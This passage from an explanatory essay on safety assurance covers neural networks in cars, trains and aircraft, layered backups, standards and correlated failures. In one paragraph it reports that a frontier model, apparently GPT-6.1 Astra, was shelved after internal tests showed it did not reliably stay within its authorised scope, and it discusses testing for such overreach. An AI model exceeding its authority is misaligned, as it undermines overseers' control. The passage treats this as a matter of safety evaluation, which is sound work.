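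Zhao and colleagues also suggest that assessors might have some confidence that a network has no avoidable error, citing the proof by Du and colleagues that gradient descent can find a global minimum. But that proof concerns the training loss and holds even for arbitrary labels, so it provides no evidence about errors on new inputs.

Restrictions and conventional parts reduce how reliable the network has to be. Suppose a machine may injure someone at most once in 10 million hours, and a person steps into its path once every 100 hours. In addition to the network, a laser scanner with conventional software can stop the machine, and it fails in one of every 10,000 such events. If the scanner and the network fail independently, the network can miss up to one person in ten and still meet the limit, since 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 is one in 10 million. A test with 29 people would be enough to support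 the claim that the network meets this requirement, whereas testing the machine as a whole would take 30 million hours.

In cars, one such design is called doer/checker/fallback. The doer, usually built from neural networks, proposes a manoeuvre, which the checker accepts or rejects. If the checker rejects it, the fallback stops the car or brings it into another state of minimal risk. If the checker and the fallback are simple enough, engineers can verify them by conventional means. The design is less useful where no state is safe, as in an aircraft far from a runway, or where no simple rule can identify a dangerous output.

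*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an arrangement for driverless freight trains. Neural networks only help to detect obstacles, and conventional software, which assessors can certify under existing railway standards, does the rest. Three two-channel modules look for obstacles, and the train goes to a safe state unless all three agree. The researchers calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They limit the claim to speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently.

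### Standards and laws in 2026

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but imposes no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The comment period for the draft of TS 22440's third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

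For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A network that misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in it has broken.

The European aviation regulator EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for systematic evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network generalises well enough. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project to find concrete ways of complying. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues were still working on how to put the idea into practice.

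The corresponding industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing it, give a target publication date of June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish further supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, in June 2027.

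The University of York's AMLAS, first published in 2021, is free guidance for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Developers who follow it derive the component's requirements from the hazards of the whole system. They then justify their choice of data, model and training settings, and test the finished model on data they did not use to develop it.

Under both EASA and AMLAS, developers have to demonstrate generalisation, mainly through tests on separate data and evidence that the data represent real use. Neither requires a global optimum for approval, which is sensible because a global optimum would not make the network safe. A poor local optimum matters to an assessor only if it makes the network miss its performance or safety requirements.

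The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to verify parameter values either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime, but sets no numerical limit. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup plans. The article does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

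The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

### Testing frontier models before release

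Conventional backups are harder to build for the most capable language models, because no simple rule separates safe answers from harmful ones. Their developers have proposed closer scrutiny of evidence instead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine evidence during training, but an argument that a model is acceptably safe would still need a stated limit on failures.

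Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing what the parameters meant or whether training had ended at a local optimum.

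Refuting a safety claim can take far fewer tests than supporting one. Suppose the claim is that a model exceeds its authority in at most one of 100,000 tasks. If it does so once in 100 test tasks, that is strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of this happening would be at most 0.1% if the claim were true. If it never does so in those 100 tasks, the tester can conclude only that the rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

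### When layers fail together

Layered safety cases rely mostly on multiplying small probabilities. If three versions of a program each fail independently on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together, the system would fail on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify this calculation for software. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately produced versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

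Networks trained on similar data may share even more of their errors. When D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of their classifier on pixelated images, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all 50. A monitor that uses a different sensor should share fewer errors with the network it checks, but difficult situations can still make both fail. Suppose a network and its monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. In one encounter in 1,000, a low sun shines into their sensors, and each misses the pedestrian half the time. In all other encounters, each misses one in 2,000. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, they both miss the same pedestrian about once in 4,000 encounters, compared with once in a million if they failed independently.

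Testing each part separately would not reveal this, and testing them together would reveal it only if the test were long enough. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would claim a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

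Restricting a system's domain of use can remove a shared cause of failure. If the car in the example does not drive when the sun is low, joint misses fall to one in 4 million. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location, but its designers must have thought of the problem to impose this restriction. If they overlooked it, low sun may also be missing from the training data, the test scenes and the monitor's rules, so several layers of evidence can fail for the same reason.

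The objection is weaker where one layer is reliable enough by itself. In the machine example, the scanner fails in one of every 10,000 events and the network in one of every ten. Even if the network failed every time the scanner did, injuries would be only ten times as frequent as with independent failures. If the scanner failed only once in 100,000 events, the machine would meet its limit without the network. Two networks that each fail once in 1,000 events could both fail up to 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Layered arguments are therefore more convincing when a conventional part provides most of the reliability than when they multiply the failure rates of several networks.

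### Where premise 4 is true

Premise 4, that proof and testing cannot establish whether a network meets a safety requirement, is too strong as a general claim. Verifiers have determined whether each standard property of the collision-avoidance networks holds, and about 30,000 representative trials without a failure can support even the strictest integrity level in IEC 61508 for functions that act on demand. These requirements can be checked without interpreting the network's parameters.

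Many requirements have no formal specification and permit very few failures, such as detecting pedestrians with at most 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Without a formal specification, engineers cannot prove that a network meets such a requirement, and testing it would take longer than any version of the network will be in use. Testing cannot establish so low a failure rate for conventional software either, but its engineers can trace the requirement through to the code. Inspecting a large network provides no comparable evidence.

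Whether limits between these extremes can be tested depends on the product. Developers with a large fleet can test for a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour within a few years if they leave the network unchanged for that long. If a conventional backup can provide most of the required safety, the limit on the network's own failure rate may be loose enough to test. Premise 4 is hardest to avoid when no such backup exists, as with a language model that gives medical advice.
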